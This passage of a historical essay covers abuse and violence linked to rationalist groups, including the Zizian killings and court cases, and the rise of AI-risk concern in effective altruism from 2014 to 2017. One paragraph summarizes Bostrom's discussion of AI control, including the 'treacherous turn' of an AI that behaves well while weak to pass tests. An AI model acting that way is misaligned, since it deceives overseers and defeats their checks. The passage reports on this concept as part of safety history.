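A case closer to Berkeley had become public in 2018, when several people accused Brent Dill of abuse. Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members borrowed some of their ideas from a role-playing game about magic. CFAR had let him help at its events, and an earlier review on its behalf had been too favourable to him. After the accusations, CFAR excluded him and published an account of its mistakes. One former member told Brennan that the worst harm came from Dill's teaching that everyone outside the group was secretly selfish. This person took a long time to learn to trust people again.

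When the Bloomberg article appeared, some LessWrong readers objected that the community had already excluded several of the accused men. The exclusions show that complaints sometimes led to action, but not how long it took or how many people never complained because the accused was a friend of their employer.

### The Zizians

The most extreme allegations concern a few people whom outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota. LaSota moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists, and attended CFAR events around 2016. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of one programme because of strange behaviour and beliefs, such as the belief that the two halves of a person's brain could have different values and genders. A committee overruled Salamon, but CFAR later stopped inviting LaSota. By 2019 LaSota and her friends had turned against CFAR, accusing it of discriminating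 against transgender women, among other things. That year police arrested four of them at a protest outside a CFAR retreat.

Investigators have linked the group to six deaths, including those of two of its own associates. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, said that tenants had stabbed him repeatedly. He shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. That New Year's Eve, Richard and Rita Zajko were killed at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 an attacker killed Lind, who was expected to testify about the stabbing. Three days later David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group, died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont.

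These cases were still in court in late 2026. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported in June that prosecutors had charged the Zajkos' daughter, Michelle, with murder, burglary and conspiracy. Prosecutors believe she did not act alone. She denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. The charge is first-degree murder, according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026).

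In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In July, Keays (2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*) reported that her lawyers question whether law enforcement accounts of the shooting are accurate. The case went more than a year without a hearing until September, when the judge said she would supervise the exchange of evidence herself and scheduled another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). A California court plans to try two people in January 2027 over the 2022 attack on Lind. Prosecutors there have also charged Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, with murdering Lind.

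LaSota faces no murder charge. She is in custody in Maryland on state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs, and on a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that she would represent herself in the federal case. Her attorneys had earlier said that she rejected the name Zizian and denied that she and her friends had formed a cult.

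Brennan argued that the beliefs themselves mattered most in this case, whereas most explanations of cults treat beliefs as excuses for what a leader makes people do. Brennan pointed especially to an unusual version of decision theory, which held that a person should always escalate when threatened. The idea starts from the sensible point that someone known never to pay blackmailers receives fewer threats. If a blackmailer would gain $100 from a victim who pays and lose $10 by carrying out the threat against one who refuses, threatening is worth it only when the chance of payment is above one in eleven.

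The argument fails if the other side doesn't know about the policy or isn't bargaining. A landlord who wants his rent, or an officer making a traffic stop, hasn't worked out how a particular stranger reasons about threats. Escalating then does all the harm of a fight without deterring anybody. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had studied related questions as mathematics, but nothing in that work requires a person to attack a landlord.

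Brennan pointed out that before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, isolation in a house with a controlling leader can't explain the killing he is accused of. Brennan also called any account of the group speculative, because no former members are willing to explain it and the other members mostly stopped talking to their old friends.

### Why some groups went wrong

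One explanation is that people depended on the same small group for work, housing and relationships. A person who falls out with an employer usually still has a home and friends. At Leverage, colleagues lived together and often dated one another, and the organisation arranged their meals, transport and post. Some members lost touch with everyone else and struggled to manage on their own after leaving. This gave a researcher much more to lose by calling a technique harmful or questioning the organisation's plan. The same pressure could discourage someone at any such organisation from doubting that AI was dangerous, whether or not the danger was real.

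Secrecy made this worse. Leverage's research groups kept their work from one another, so the ordinary groups could not see what was happening in the others. Leverage also disliked dismissing people and moved them between groups instead, including some who were being hurt and some who were hurting colleagues. Outsiders sometimes added to the isolation unintentionally, because members who had to defend Leverage at every party tended to stop going.

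Yet many people shared houses with colleagues without suffering such harm. Mike Blume, the physics student who had joined the institute's fellows in 2009, lived at Benton House, which Brennan called the first rationalist group house. He arrived depressed, lonely and out of work, and believed that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. The people around him helped him learn useful skills, and he became less depressed and more settled. He now thinks nobody could live with that sense of urgency forever. He became a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

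Blume's story also makes it harder to say that believing the world was at stake made people ill. Most of the thousands of people who have accepted the argument about AI have gone on living fairly ordinary lives. But the belief can justify nearly any sacrifice. It did for the followers of Dill who gave him time and money because they thought he would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed. The belief is hardest on people who feel the danger but lack the skills to address it. Some of them will do anything to fix their own minds, so a group that promises to do this is very attractive to them.

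Brennan found a clearer difference in how members spent their days. People from the groups that went well remembered writing posts, playing games and helping someone immigrate, while people in the groups that went badly had talked for hours about psychology and each other's motives. One recalled a ten-hour conversation about whether eating the last chip revealed an intention to let down one's comrades. A programmer soon finds out whether a program works, but a debugging group had no such test to show that it had misread a colleague's mind. The long sessions also made small quarrels seem enormous.

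Leverage's groups make a useful comparison because they had the same leader and mostly the same living arrangements. The team that helped create the cryptocurrency Reserve worked better than the groups that spent their time on long psychological debugging sessions, which even members at the time thought were more like a cult. However, people were not assigned to groups at random, so those who were already unhappy may have been drawn to the psychological work.

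CFAR also taught people to examine their own minds, and at times it confused teaching, management and therapy. But it mostly tested new exercises on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the exercises that didn't seem to help. A participant in debugging sessions with Salamon said that the helper's job was to assist, but that a higher-status helper still had a lot of power. This participant had at first been too willing to defer to her. Untested techniques therefore seem to have been most dangerous when the person using them was also a boss or a housemate, and when the sessions had no natural end.

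Taylor gave Brennan another reason. Rationalists believed society was badly wrong about important things, especially AI, and concluded that they should think for themselves. Some were not very good at it. Others let someone in the community who seemed to have got further think for them, and so lost both their own judgement and the checks that experts provide. The distrust of experts that had led some people to worry early about AI, and later about COVID-19, could also lead them to follow an unreliable teacher.

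Drawing on these cases, Brennan advised people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the community, and distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, particularly ones that conclude harm is permissible. Brennan also wanted the community to be honest about how few people would ever get jobs in AI safety.

### What nobody has counted

None of this shows whether rationalists suffered more harm than similar people elsewhere. Brennan's interviewees were not a representative sample. Brennan chose them for their connection with troubled groups and knew some of them personally, which helped them speak frankly. One interviewee suggested that the community might be no more dysfunctional than others, only more interesting, and a murder with an unusual philosophy behind it does get far more attention than an ordinary one.

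The rate of harm also depends on whom one counts as part of the community. If nine people had a breakdown in some year, that would be 1 per cent of a group the size of CFAR's 909 alumni, but 10 per cent of a core of ninety people who worked for the community's organisations, if all nine belonged to it. It is unclear from the accounts which group to use, and nobody has a reliable count of the breakdowns.

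Even an accurate rate of mental illness would need a comparison. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's Sequences appealed especially to people with serious problems who hoped to become wiser and more capable. Many were mentally ill, poor or estranged from their families before they came, so a high rate might reflect who joined. But a harmful group could look healthy on average if it also helped a lot of people like Blume.

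Most people who attended workshops or lived in shared houses have never reported anything like what Curzi or Taylor described. This is good evidence that such harm was not a normal result of taking part, though some people who were harmed may not have said so. Taylor waited four years before she wrote about MIRI, so a count of complaints in 2018 would have missed hers. To find the true rate, researchers would have to follow everyone who arrived in a given year, including those who left quickly, and compare them with similar young people who took demanding jobs in other fields.

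## 2014 to 2015: AI risk reaches scientists, billionaires and a divided EA movement

At the start of 2014, most people working on existential risk from AI knew one another. By mid-2015, a book on the subject had become a bestseller, thousands of people had signed an open letter about AI research, and Elon Musk had given $10 million. The attention also started an argument among effective altruists. Some had joined the movement to fight poverty and were dismayed by what they heard at its conference.

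### Deep learning and the sale of DeepMind

AI was improving quickly by then. In deep learning, a program passes data through many layers of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce its errors. The idea was decades old, but researchers had long lacked the data and computing power it needed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet's annual photograph-labelling contest. The right label was missing from their network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

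DeepMind combined deep learning with learning from reward. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that used a single method to learn seven simple Atari video games from the screen images and the score, without being told the rules. It beat an expert human player at three of them.

Google agreed to buy DeepMind the following month. According to press reports, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, though Google never announced who sat on it. The deal made it harder to argue that nobody serious was trying to build general AI, since one of the world's richest companies had now paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a team with that stated aim, though it didn't show that advanced AI would be dangerous.

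### What *Superintelligence* added

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. LessWrong readers already knew much of its argument about a machine's goals and need for resources, but it had been scattered across blog posts and conference papers. Bostrom put it in one book, published by Oxford University Press, that professors could review and newspapers could recommend.

He also made some of the ideas more exact. Yudkowsky had compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as "optimisation power", the skilled effort going into the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. If the difficulty stays the same and people do all the work at a steady pace, the system's intelligence, I, rises in a straight line. If the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with I, so the rate of improvement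 is kI, where k is a constant, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals.

If improving the system also becomes easier in proportion to its intelligence, I, the rate of improvement is kI², and each doubling takes half as long as the last. A system that needed a year for its first doubling would need six months for the second and three for the third, and mathematically its intelligence would become infinite after two years. If improvement instead becomes harder in proportion to I, the added effort and difficulty cancel out, and progress is steady again. Nobody knew how the difficulty would change, so the formula could not show that a takeoff would be fast, though Bostrom thought it probably would be. Robin Hanson, who expected gradual progress, could accept the formula but dispute the values used in it.

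Much of the book is about control. Bostrom considered how to limit what an AI can do, such as by cutting it off from the outside world, and how to give it safe goals, and he examined how each approach could fail. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. He also named an older worry, that an AI with bad goals would behave well only while it was weak, the "treacherous turn". If so, laboratory tests would not distinguish a safe AI from a dangerous one that was waiting to become stronger.

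Bostrom also took up Karnofsky's question about tool AI. He distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-term aims without further orders. He doubted that tools would avoid the problem, since a program that searches widely enough for a solution may find one its users never intended. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) classed OpenAI's ChatGPT as an oracle and its Custom GPTs of November 2023, which users could link to actions, as genies.

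### Who praised the book and who attacked it

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called *Superintelligence* a "dense meditation" and noted with some surprise that it had become a New York Times bestseller. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes his tweet alongside similar warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

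These were the famous endorsements that Karnofsky had found missing in 2012, but none of the four men was an AI researcher. Support from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, answered his objection better. Russell had published a newspaper article about the danger with Hawking and two other physicists in May 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, so the book was not the only cause of the change in mood.

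The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books that October and dismissed the danger because computers have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose proposal about smiling faces Yudkowsky had criticised, responded in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought the worry was needless, and argued in a blog post that AI was a tool and not a threat. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for correcting popular myths but complained that neither man had really engaged with Bostrom's ideas. The complaint seems right about Searle, at least, because Bostrom's argument only requires a system to choose actions that further a goal. DeepMind's program did this when it chose moves that raised its score, though it presumably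 had no desires in Searle's sense.

Edward Moore Geist of Stanford raised a different objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His 2015 article, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, traced Bostrom's book to ideas that had been building up for decades. Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that Bostrom offered "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". Geist wanted extraordinary evidence that machines could become so powerful, given how hard researchers had found it to make them intelligent at all. But he agreed with Bostrom and Musk that people should start thinking about the ethics of AI. Some transhumanists disliked the book for another reason. One complained in an essay for IEET, a think tank friendly to transhumanism, that Bostrom saw risk only as a threat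 and never as an opportunity.

Both sides also claimed the support of AI researchers. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the field's main American association. About 25 per cent thought superintelligence would never arrive, and BioEdge reported that 92 per cent placed it "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a figure that combined those who answered "never" with those who expected it to take more than 25 years. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers that question, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

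Only 29 of the hundred had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as fifteen people. The two results are also compatible, because a researcher could expect superintelligence in forty years and still think it had a 15 per cent chance of ending badly.

### The Future of Life Institute and Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute near Boston in 2014 with four others. Jaan Tallinn was already a donor to MIRI and a director of DeepMind. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student at Harvard and belonged to Boston's rationalist community. Anthony Aguirre taught cosmology at Santa Cruz, south of the Bay Area, and Meia Chita-Tegmark studied psychology. The founders therefore knew the people in Berkeley well, but the institute was not one of the Berkeley organisations, which probably made it easier for other professors to accept its invitations.

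Its first large meeting took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept journalists out so that researchers could speak freely. DeepMind's three founders and Musk came, as did well-known researchers including Russell, Sutskever, Thomas Dietterich and Richard Sutton. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Hibbard and Geoff Anders of Leverage also attended. Many of them had argued online or ignored one another for years before spending that weekend at the same hotel.

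A few days later, the institute published an open letter that described AI's possible benefits as huge, mentioned an end to disease and poverty, and called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer attached document listed research topics, including unemployment, the law on driverless cars, proving that software works as intended, and keeping control of very capable systems.

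The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, ask anyone to slow down, or say when the problem would become urgent. This helps explain why more than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun, the Facebook researcher whom journalists often quoted as a sceptic. Signatories endorsed AI safety as a proper research subject without necessarily sharing Yudkowsky's fears, although some newspapers reported the letter as a warning about killer machines. The letter still mattered, because a young researcher who wanted to work on safety could now point to famous people who had called it worthwhile.

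### What Musk's money paid for

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. AI Impacts put the whole field's spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, so his gift was nearly six times that. Almost 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, whose interest in AI had grown since the conference, supplied roughly $1.2 million of that money.

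The grants ranged from about $20,000 to $1.5 million and averaged about $190,000. The largest paid for an AI policy centre led by Bostrom and run jointly from Oxford and Cambridge. Three projects, including Russell's at Berkeley, studied how an AI could work out what people want by watching what they do. Others covered AI systems that can explain their decisions, the economic effects of automation, and human control of weapons. MIRI received $250,000, less than 4 per cent of the total, and CFAR received one of the smaller grants for its workshop for AI students.

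Most of the money therefore went to university researchers who had not worked on existential risk before, and some of it paid for work that had little to do with extinction. People who thought, like Yudkowsky, that only a handful of mathematicians could help would have expected little from the grants. Jacob Steinhardt had argued in 2013 that ordinary AI researchers could contribute, and the grants were a fairly cheap way to test whether he was right.

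### OpenAI and the argument about openness

Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop people from building advanced AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later, while the two men were fighting in court. On 11 December 2015 they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit research company in San Francisco with Musk and Altman as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Its backers, who included Peter Thiel, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million.

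OpenAI's founders promised to work for the benefit of humanity as a whole and encouraged their researchers to publish papers and code. People worried about AI risk disagreed about whether OpenAI was good news. It was well funded and its founders took the danger seriously, but they had responded by starting another project to build advanced AI.

A week after the announcement, Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that openness could increase the danger from AI. If a careful team is a year ahead of a careless one and needs six extra months to make its AI safe, it can take that time and still finish first, as long as it keeps its methods private. If it publishes everything, the careless team catches up and has no reason to wait. This argument depends on takeoff being fast. If AI improves gradually, many groups will have systems of similar strength, and sharing may stop any one of them from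 dominating the rest.

The dispute continued into the next summer. In an article listed in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), Krakovna explained that some people feared letting one company decide an AI's values, while others feared what anyone might do with a published design. OpenAI's leaders had taken the second fear seriously from early on. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's post, and Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published these emails only in 2024, so the outsiders who debated its openness in 2016 did not know that its founders already expected to give some of it up.

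### A weekend at Google

The first EA Global, the successor to Leverage's summits, took place at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015, according to NextBillion's reprint of the start of Dylan Matthews's Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, discussed AI on the main panel.

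Matthews had written admiringly about effective altruists who took well-paid jobs to give to health charities. He went to Mountain View expecting to hear mainly about malaria nets and farm animals, but found that most people he met wanted to talk about AI. He reported that several called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. In his article, published on 10 August, he made three main complaints: the case for prioritizing AI risk rested on meaninglessly small probabilities, it suited the interests of the computer scientists who made it, and it drew attention away from people who needed help now.

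The programme also covered other subjects. Just before the AI panel, attendees heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed about $100 million a year of Google's giving to causes such as education. Jeff Kaufman gave a talk called *Why Global Poverty?*, in which he named existential risk and animal suffering among the main competing causes. He concluded that building the movement mattered most and that poverty was the best cause to support directly in the meantime. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk in the talk.

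### Testing the numbers

Some attendees had told Matthews that even an "infinitesimally" better chance of saving 10⁵² future people outweighed any work on poverty. This argument had the same form as Pascal's mugging, with a charity in place of the mugger. His reply, reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), was that the same logic could be used to defend almost anything, including a wizard's demands.

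The 10⁵² figure came from Bostrom, who had estimated how many hundred-year lives were possible if people settled other solar systems and ran minds on computers. He gave the estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, and wrote that lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But that reduction is 10⁻²⁰ as a fraction, so the expected number of lives saved is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰. Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion, though the error didn't affect his conclusion. Matthews then slightly misread him, writing that the reduction would save a hundred billion more lives than preventing a billion deaths, when Bostrom had written a hundred billion times as much.

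Matthews's main point holds despite these slips. He imagined that giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives on average, or by only 10⁻⁶⁵, which would save 10⁻¹³ of a life. He argued that nobody understood AI well enough to know which figure was closer.

Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people did know, because no sensible estimate is that small. To show how small it was, he described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite then hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. He thought this made the story ten times more likely than Matthews's lower figure. The two are actually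 equal, because he miscounted the zeros by one, but the error barely affects his argument.

A better objection to Alexander's argument is that he treated the lower figure as the chance that something happens, while a donor wants to know how much a gift changes the chance of extinction. Suppose a gift has one chance in a billion of preventing a catastrophe, and almost the same chance of causing one by speeding up AI research. Neither chance is absurdly small, but the difference between them could be, and it could also be negative. Multiplying by 10⁵² then magnifies the harm of a bad gift as much as the benefit of a good one. Matthews could have made this objection, because he also worried that AI safety research might bring the danger closer, but he raised that worry as a separate complaint.

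Ryan Carey answered that complaint in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, pointing out that people could also work on forecasting or talk to politicians, and that it would be odd if every approach backfired. Like Alexander, he added that the movement did not rely on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle and had not recommended paying the mugger. Carey quoted Robert Wiblin, who had estimated the chance that one campaign volunteer changes the result of an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Wiblin had never heard anyone call volunteering irrational for that reason.

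Carey was less careful about uncertainty. He argued that someone unsure about the questions Matthews raised, such as whether human-level AI is possible and whether it could overpower people, should put the odds closer to 50 per cent than to 10⁻⁵⁰. That is reasonable for each question alone, but if four independent claims each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 6 per cent. A donor must still multiply that by the chance that the money helps.

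The dispute looks different if we count only the roughly 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 and leave out the 10⁵² future people. Saving a life with malaria nets then cost very roughly $3,000, by GiveWell's estimates, so Musk's $10 million could have saved about 3,300 people. To save as many on average, the AI grants had to lower the chance of extinction by about one in two million. For a gift of $1,000, the figure is one in 22 billion. These probabilities are small but far larger than 10⁻⁶⁵, and people can discuss them without any view about future generations, so the supporters were right that their guess did not have to be absurd. But Matthews was right that they were guessing, because nobody in 2015 could show that the grants would lower the risk by even one in two million.

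Carey also thought that future people need not count equally. If each of the next twelve generations were the same size as the present one but mattered a tenth as much, together they would matter 1.2 times as much as the present generation. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument persuades only people who think that failing to create a person is a loss.

### Computer scientists and the poor

Matthews suspected that the interest in AI reflected effective altruists' own backgrounds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes him writing that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science was the best way to save the world. Carey protested that critics would have called people worried about AI ignorant if they lacked computer science training, and called them self-interested if they had it. He added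 that Bostrom had started as a philosopher and that Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI himself.

These examples show that some leading figures changed direction because of the argument, but they do little to explain why so many programmers found it convincing. The programmers' background was a good reason to check the case with people from other backgrounds, as Karnofsky would try to do in 2016, but it could not show that the case was wrong. Doctors also have an interest in believing that medicine matters, and they are still right about it.

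Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that members who put AI first were a minority, and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible". They partly accepted the charge that effective altruists were too self-congratulatory, and pointed out that the Centre employed someone full time to make the movement more inclusive. Alexander also wanted room for everyone. He gave less than a third of his own donations to existential risk and admitted that he could not justify the figure. But he warned Matthews, who cared deeply about farm animals, that others could use his arguments to exclude animal welfare from the movement.

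In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews wrote that he had been plainly wrong to dismiss people who expected AI to transform the world. He had assumed that if the danger were real, governments, banks and most computer scientists would already be preparing for it. By 2026 he worked for Open Philanthropy, which had changed its name, so he was praising a cause that his employer funds. AI's progress since 2015 still supports him on this point, but it does not settle whether the donations of 2015 made anyone safer, which was the subject of his original calculations.

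### What effective altruists themselves preferred

Surveys from the time show that the people Matthews met were not typical of the movement. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, covered 813 people who identified with the movement. Respondents could name as many causes as they liked, and 579 named poverty, while 332 named AI. Only 441 named AI, another existential risk or the far future. Donations followed a similar pattern, as 211 people gave to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 gave to MIRI.

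In November 2015, three months after the conference, volunteers asked effective altruists the stricter question of which cause should be the top priority. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* reported that 37 per cent of 2,352 respondents chose poverty. Research on how to choose between causes came second with 9.4 per cent, so AI must have received less than that. The 2017 survey included the same question.

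| Survey | Question | Poverty | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Causes supported (any number) | 71% | 41% |
| 2015 | Top priority | 37% | under 9.4% |
| 2017 | Top priority | 41% | 16% |

None of these surveys used a random sample. In 2014 the organisers advertised on LessWrong but could not get GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism to share the survey. They thought this was the best they could do, but Bernadette Young, who had helped launch Giving What We Can, disagreed. Recruiting through LessWrong might have inflated the measured support for AI work. Of respondents who came through LessWrong, 45.5 per cent supported work on existential risk, compared with 40 per cent of those from the movement's Facebook group and 33.9 per cent of those the organisers contacted personally. The published table marks this difference as statistically significant, but the text calls it insignificant.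 The text is probably right, since chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in twelve.

In the 2014 survey, 49 respondents lived in the Bay Area, more than anywhere else, but the published results do not give their preferred causes. The earliest comparison is in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017). In the Bay Area, 62.7 per cent of respondents considered AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6 per cent elsewhere. Bay Area residents were 3.7 per cent of the sample but 9.6 per cent of those who put AI first. The survey cannot show whether living there persuaded people to prioritise AI or people already worried about AI moved there.

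Opinion was shifting outside the Bay Area too. The share of survey respondents who wanted the movement to spend nothing on AI fell from about 16 per cent in the earlier surveys to about 6 per cent in 2017. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) followed 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Thirty-six had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven had lowered it, while nine had raised poverty and seventeen had lowered it. People who fill in two surveys are probably more committed than most, and the sample would miss anyone who left the movement because of its interest in AI. The trend continued, and AI eventually overtook poverty. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) found that 35 per cent of respondents rated AI risk a top priority and 30 per cent global health and poverty.

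## 2014 to 2017: Open Philanthropy changes its mind and funds AI safety

Many effective altruists came to see AI risk as a priority in these years, but Holden Karnofsky was one of the few who could direct large donations to it. In 2012 he had advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute, because he doubted its theory, its plan and its staff. By 2017 he was running Open Philanthropy, formerly GiveWell Labs, which aimed to provide about half of the same institute's budget and had promised $30 million to OpenAI.

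Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long Open Philanthropy document from September 2016. A summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), appeared on 6 September, the day MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. He was therefore defending his decisions as well as recalling how he reached them, but readers can check parts of his account against his earlier writing.

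### Why the experts' silence had convinced him

From 2007, Karnofsky accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that it would not automatically share human values. But he did not feel qualified to judge the rest of the argument that AI was dangerous, so he paid most attention to who believed it, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise did. He assumed that any really important subject would have its own experts, and he thought these experts probably had strong objections to the institute's views that they had not bothered to write down.

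In 2011 he thought his distinction between tools and agents was the missing objection. None of the institute's supporters could explain to his satisfaction why future AI was likely to be an agent, while friends who did technical work outside the community often found the idea of a tool natural. His best guess was that computer scientists ignored the institute because they saw the same flaw. Since this was a claim about what other people thought, he could later check it.

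He also distrusted his own sympathy for the institute's supporters, because he suspected that he and they gave too much weight to anything argued in their style. When he tried their arguments on friends, the usual reaction was that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He decided that he should become less like the supporters and more like people who had achieved something.

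### What the experts turned out to think

After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and could tell him about their colleagues. He gathered that most of them were not interested in MIRI's questions and that some feared looking unserious, but that they did not necessarily have definite reasons for dismissing the danger. Open Philanthropy began a short investigation in January 2014. That June he wrote that people were probably neglecting a problem they could do something about, and that he hoped to make it a priority if this proved correct.

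*Superintelligence* came out the following month. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought Bostrom made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky's friends in the field had the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. He also saw no AI researcher object that advanced AI could be a tool, which counted against his theory about why they had been silent.

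Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and sent representatives. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as support for Bostrom's arguments. But reports from the meeting convinced him that the experts had no strong hidden objections. He now thought that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the danger, and that nobody had clearly studied it more carefully than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

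Suppose, for example, that someone gives the argument about AI a 50 per cent chance of being sound. They think experts would certainly stay silent if it were flawed, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing so if it were sound. The experts' silence then lowers the chance that the argument is sound to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If the person later learns that the experts had hardly considered the argument and would have been silent either way, the chance returns to 50 per cent, but goes no higher, because the experts still haven't given any evidence of danger. Karnofsky had lost his main reason for doubt, but he still had to judge whether the argument and the people making it deserved trust.

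Progress in AI had meanwhile weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, so it is an agent from the start. It may be harder to build a good adviser this way. Deep neural networks also made it very difficult to see how a program had reached its answer. In 2012 Karnofsky had recognized that agents might be easier to build than tools and that software might be hard to understand, but he had thought both unlikely.

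### Trusting people and untested arguments

Karnofsky thought better of MIRI once it was better run, and he came to respect effective altruists in general. Carl Shulman particularly impressed him. Shulman knew a great deal about many subjects and, in Karnofsky's view, read research as critically as GiveWell did. Talking to staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute also persuaded Karnofsky that they did not rely on Pascal's mugging. They usually gave positive reasons why an important scenario had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance.

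Open Philanthropy's search for causes further raised Karnofsky's opinion of the effective altruism movement. Between 2013 and 2015 its staff compared many causes and chose several that effective altruists were already excited about, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics. Karnofsky concluded that the movement's enthusiasm was a good guide to what he would find promising after more study. This agreement is weaker evidence of the movement's good judgment than it looks, because Open Philanthropy shared the movement's aims and employed some of its members, so the two could easily have reached the same conclusions even if they were wrong.

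He had also changed his mind about what useful work looks like. In 2007 he thought people mostly succeeded through trial and error, and AI safety offered few chances for that. GiveWell Labs then examined 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many looked more impressive than he had expected, even though the donors had received little feedback. He also read about laboratories such as Bell Labs that had produced great inventions with little competition. He was most struck by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to reach conclusions that shocked people around 1800, including that slavery should end and that homosexual acts should be legal.

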